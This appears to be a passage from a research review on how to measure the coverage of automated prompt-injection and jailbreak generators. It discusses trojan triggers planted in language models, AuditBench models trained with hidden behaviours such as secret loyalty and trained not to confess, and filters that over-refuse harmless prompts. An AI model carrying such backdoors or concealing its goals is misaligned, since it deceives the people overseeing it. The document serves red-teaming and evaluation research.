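The count depends on the number of images. A perfect generator would produce about 632 combinations in 1,000 images, 993 in 5,000 and practically all 1,000 in 10,000. The count also depends on the classifier. Suppose a GAN never draws a red 7, so it can produce only 900 combinations, and the classifier mislabels 1% of digits, with errors spread evenly over the other nine. In 10,000 images, the classifier will report a red 7 about eleven times, raising the count to about 910.

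GANs often miss many of the modes in their training data. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, explain why the training objective may not reveal this. A common objective is the largest difference in average score that any permitted discriminator f can produce between the real distribution p and the generated distribution q:

W(p, q) = max over f of |E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)]|

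If the permitted discriminators are too simple, a generator that only repeats a limited set of stored examples can bring this difference close to zero, even if the real data have far more modes. Permitting every function with slope at most 1 solves that problem. The result is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

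But the Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples. Bai and colleagues give the example of a high-dimensional Gaussian, scaled so that a typical point lies at a distance of 1 from the centre. Two random points are then about 1.4 apart, and very few pairs are much closer. Two samples from this same distribution therefore appear far apart unless each contains an enormous number of points, so the estimated distance is large even when the generator is perfect.

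A coverage measure needs two checks. It should detect modes that the evaluator has deliberately removed, and it should give a good score when both batches come from the same source. For k-NN coverage, a formula gives the expected score in the second check.

Bai and colleagues avoid both failures by designing the discriminators for a particular type of generator. For several types, including mixtures of Gaussians, they prove that a small difference guarantees a small Wasserstein distance. They mostly assume that the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly, which nobody can assume of an attack generator.

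Success on artificial data doesn't carry over easily to text. In two dimensions, 98.9% of the points in a Gaussian cluster lie within three standard deviations of its centre. In ten dimensions only 47% do, and in a 384-dimensional embedding practically none do, because a typical point is almost 20 standard deviations away. The counting rule would reject nearly every correct sample there. A digit classifier is also much more reliable than a classifier of attack techniques. Finally, the digits in a stacked image are independent, whereas an attack's technique affects its wording and length.

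A better test for text uses real attacks whose techniques people have checked. The evaluator assembles four batches of equal size, all of them attacks that work on the target:

| | One template | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Three techniques | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
| Ten techniques | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |

A measure of technique coverage should score batches 3 and 4 well above batches 1 and 2, and its scores should hardly differ between the columns. Generators A and B in the ten-family example correspond to batches 2 and 3, and a measure of wording would wrongly score A above B. The evaluator can then remove techniques from batch 4 one at a time, replacing their attacks with more attacks that use the remaining techniques, and check that the score falls each time. The human check matters because a model asked for one technique may use another, as AutoPI's generator sometimes did.

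### Targets with planted faults

An evaluator can test a coverage measure on a batch of attacks whose modes are already known. To include the search for attacks in the test, the evaluator can plant faults in the target and count how many the generator finds. The share found is the true recall, at least for the planted faults.

The faults in early contests were trojans, also called backdoors. A model with a trojan behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, then does what the person who planted the trojan chose. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 gave participants Pythia language models and a list of malicious strings that the models could generate. Participants had to find the phrases that triggered each string. Recall measured how closely their phrases resembled the planted triggers, and the reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR) measured how often their phrases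 made the model produce the string.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than high REASR. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best recall was about 0.17. Random guessing scored 0.14 because the score gives credit for short runs of words that match by accident. The best methods got about 3% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and three baseline methods did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.105 and 0.131.

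The contest is unusually clear evidence that success rates don't measure coverage, because methods could break the models reliably without finding the planted triggers. But low recall of planted faults doesn't prove low coverage of the attack space either. Many of the phrases that worked were unintended triggers, which nobody had planted but which caused the same behaviour. These are real failures of the model, yet a generator that found a thousand of them and none of the planted triggers would have a recall no better than chance.

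Some contests don't require participants to recover the fault. In many rounds of TrojAI, a US research programme on trojans, participants only had to tell poisoned models from clean ones. Many used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that reliably causes the suspected behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) counts the approach as successful in more than half of the rounds, but notes that it can be less effective when several triggers cause the same behaviour. Finding one trigger is enough to identify a poisoned model, so a test of coverage has to count how many triggers a detector finds.

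More recent benchmarks plant behaviours instead of trigger phrases. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training some versions on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the models and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if a language model judged that one of the guesses matched the planted behaviour.

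The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. Success rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Another tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor. Success fell to 30.9% with this tool, but the agent found different behaviours than it did without it.

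| Runs that found the behaviour, of 64 | Conversation only | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 | 41 |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 | 37 |
| Average of the two | 60% | 61% |

The two set-ups have almost equal average success rates, but these averages don't show how well the set-ups complement each other. If runs succeed independently, one run of each would find 85% of these behaviours on average, while two runs of the conversation-only set-up would find 73%.

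The success rate per run also differs from the share of faults that the agent can find. Using conversation alone, the agent found deference to users in 27% of runs. At that rate, 16 independent runs would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The actual chance could be much lower if all the successes came from one or two of the four models with that behaviour.

AuditBench uses planted weaknesses to test auditing tools, but they can also be used to test coverage measures. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 weaknesses, and two generators find eight and six of them, with four in common. Capture–recapture estimates a total of 8 × 6/4 = 12, so the first generator seems to have found 67% of the weaknesses when it has actually found 40%. The evaluator can detect this error only because they planted the weaknesses and know the true total.

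Such a test needs many faults. With only 14, a measured recall of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The investigator also must not know the possible faults in advance. An investigator that had memorised AuditBench's 14 behaviours could list ten of them without querying the target and would be right 71% of the time.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

AuditBench provides some evidence that the method of planting matters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, because models that readily admit their hidden behaviour seemed unrealistic. The best tool found 87% of behaviours planted through documents when this training was weaker and 83% when it was stronger. For behaviours planted through example conversations, the tool brought only modest gains, which largely disappeared with the stronger training. The study used the same 14 behaviours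 throughout, so a single recall figure would partly reflect how they were planted.

Trojans also differ from natural weaknesses in how varied their triggers are. A typical trojan responds to a specific phrase or pattern, and the TrojAI report notes that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger. A natural jailbreak family has a huge number of possible wordings, none of which anyone intended to work. This variety could make natural weaknesses easier to find, but it also makes it harder to decide when a generator has found a new one.

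AuditBench's planted behaviours correspond more closely to harmful goals than to attack techniques. A test of technique coverage would need targets that resist most techniques but fail against a particular one. The developer could train a model to refuse a harmful request in every form except, say, as part of a translation exercise. The test could still include only techniques that somebody had thought of.

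Weaknesses that developers found and later fixed would be more natural test cases, because nobody designed them for the test. Damianakis and Psounis cite one from Anthropic, where training a model to recognise injections in the output of its tools left early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted. A developer who keeps such versions could check whether a generator finds the weakness without being told about it. These test cases would still be biased towards faults that somebody managed to find.

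### Training a defender on the attacks

Since developers use successful attacks to harden models, an evaluator can also train a defender on one generator's attacks and test it on attack families that were not in its training data. Lee and colleagues did something similar by training copies of Gemma 2B on different attackers' prompts.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) motivate their defence, ReTA, with an experiment. They trained an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on fixed injection templates and attacks from RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates, ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow. On InjecAgent, an attack family absent from the training set, the attack success rate was 30.7% for the trained agent and 25.7% for the undefended one.

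Damianakis and Psounis attribute this increase to adding the generated attacks, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. The 25.7% rate is for an agent with no adversarial training, and they didn't train an agent in the same way on the fixed templates alone, so those templates could have caused some or all of the increase. The increase is also small, at 21 of 420 test cases, or about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples.

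Average ASR over five supposedly unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but this doesn't show that the defence generalised, so it doesn't refute the claim that narrow attacks make poor training data. Two of the five families, ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow, are the templates on which the generated attacks had clustered. Their ASRs on the undefended agent were 27.4% and 41.9%. If training had reduced both to zero and changed nothing else, the average would have fallen to 19.4%, almost exactly the reported result. An evaluator should therefore exclude every family that the generator rediscovered during training.

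He and colleagues also tested whether a measure of novelty predicts how useful the attacks are for training. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and an algorithm tries to reconstruct the description's embedding from a small number of reusable components. This is called dictionary learning, and it solves

minimise ½‖X − VA‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in A)

where the columns of X are the embeddings, those of V are the components, and A records how much of each component goes into each strategy. The second term keeps most of A at zero, so that each strategy uses only a few components. A judge then rates how well the chosen components explain the attack, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Attacks with a low score use strategies that the dictionary doesn't contain.

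One experiment trained RL-Hammer with and without a reward for unexplained strategies, and divided each run into five phases of 50 steps. It used the attacks from each phase to train a new defender, then tested that defender on another attack family, ChatInject. The scores came from a separate dictionary that stayed fixed throughout.

| | Score, first phase | Score, last phase | Defender's ASR, first phase | Defender's ASR, last phase |
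|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| Diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

Within each run, the defender's ASR moved in the same direction as the score, as hoped, but the score predicts little between runs. The first phases of the two runs had nearly equal scores, yet their defenders failed 20% and 50% of the time. The run with the diversity reward took five phases to produce a defender as good as plain RL-Hammer's first. With one run of each kind, this is weak evidence that the measure works.

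A broader training set is often also larger, so a fair test must keep the number of attacks constant. According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) did this for jailbreaks. It used dictionary learning to identify the skills that jailbreaks share, and found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as a training set of fixed size covered more of those skills. This supports the idea that coverage matters for training. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's own attacks, and they leave a comparison with other attackers' training sets to future work.

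Even a well-controlled experiment of this kind tests coverage only indirectly, because the result depends heavily on how the defender learns. He and colleagues trained one agent to check before each action whether the action followed from the user's request.

| Agent | ASR, five fixed families | ASR, adaptive genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
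| Adversarial training | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

Adding the reasoning step lowered ASR on the fixed families by 15 points. An evaluator who tested two generators against different defenders could easily mistake such a drop for a difference in coverage.

A defender can also get a low ASR by refusing too much. The agent without the reasoning step had a completion rate on ordinary tasks 12 points lower than the undefended agent's, so it may have avoided some attacks because it was less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, reports that training on every successful generated attack made the filters block too many harmless prompts. The developers therefore used only some of the attacks and added nearly as many harmless questions about the same subjects. A generator with wide coverage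 could look worse in a defender test if more of its attacks had to be left out of training for this reason.

Conversely, a narrow training set can produce a defender that passes the test. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of SecAlign, a defence trained on two simple types of attack. It seemed robust to stronger, unseen attacks, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor. Good results on a few held-out families may mean only that those families were easy to resist.

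### What two coverage figures must share

Comparing two results from a measure that has passed such tests raises a further problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the two rates be comparable. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately reflect the quantity it is meant to measure.

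They define that quantity through a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts: an ideal criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The evaluator must also state how the results of single attempts combine into one figure. For coverage, the quantity could be

expected coverage = Σ wᵢ × P(at least one attack from family i succeeds within the budget)

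where wᵢ is the weight of family i. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they estimate this quantity with the same families, weights, threat model and budget.

The number of attempts can determine whether an attack family counts as covered. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that persuasion attacks succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 34% chance of producing at least one success against Fable 5 and would almost always produce one against Fable 5.1. After 1,000 attempts, persuasion would probably count as covered for both. The study also distinguishes families that were not tested on a target from those that were tested but never succeeded. Counting an untested family as a zero would make the target look safer than the evidence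 supports, so a comparison between targets should include only families tested on both.

The validity of a coverage measure depends partly on the goals it counts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activity from a published benchmark, which were meant to violate companies' usage policies. Only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A generator that got a model to comply with all ten would gain goal coverage mostly from answers that the policy may well allow.

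The judge's errors may also differ between attack families. Attacks that contain strings of nonsense characters can make a target produce meaningless replies, which some judges mark as harmful. A family of such attacks could then count as covered even if none of them succeeded. An evaluator should report the judge's error rates for each family and each target, because a single overall accuracy figure could hide this problem.

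Detailed records make it possible to correct some differences after the experiment, as the table shows.

| What must match | Possible correction | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Usually none without new attacks | – |
| Judge | Have one judge assess all the replies again | Every attack and reply |
| Budget | Cut the longer run to the length of the shorter | The order of the attempts |
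| Division into families | Label all the successful attacks with one taxonomy | The full text of each attack |
| Number of successes | Average over random subsets of equal size, as in the AutoPI comparison | Every successful attack |

Cutting a run short shows how an attacker would perform with a smaller budget only if it would have behaved the same way under that budget. An attacker that spends its first 500 attempts exploring and then refines what it found would look worse after 500 attempts than if its developer had planned for 500 from the start. Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes shows how varied their successes are, while comparing them at equal budgets shows how many families a team would find for the same effort. If one attacker succeeds ten times as often as another, the two comparisons may favour different attackers, and both results can be correct.
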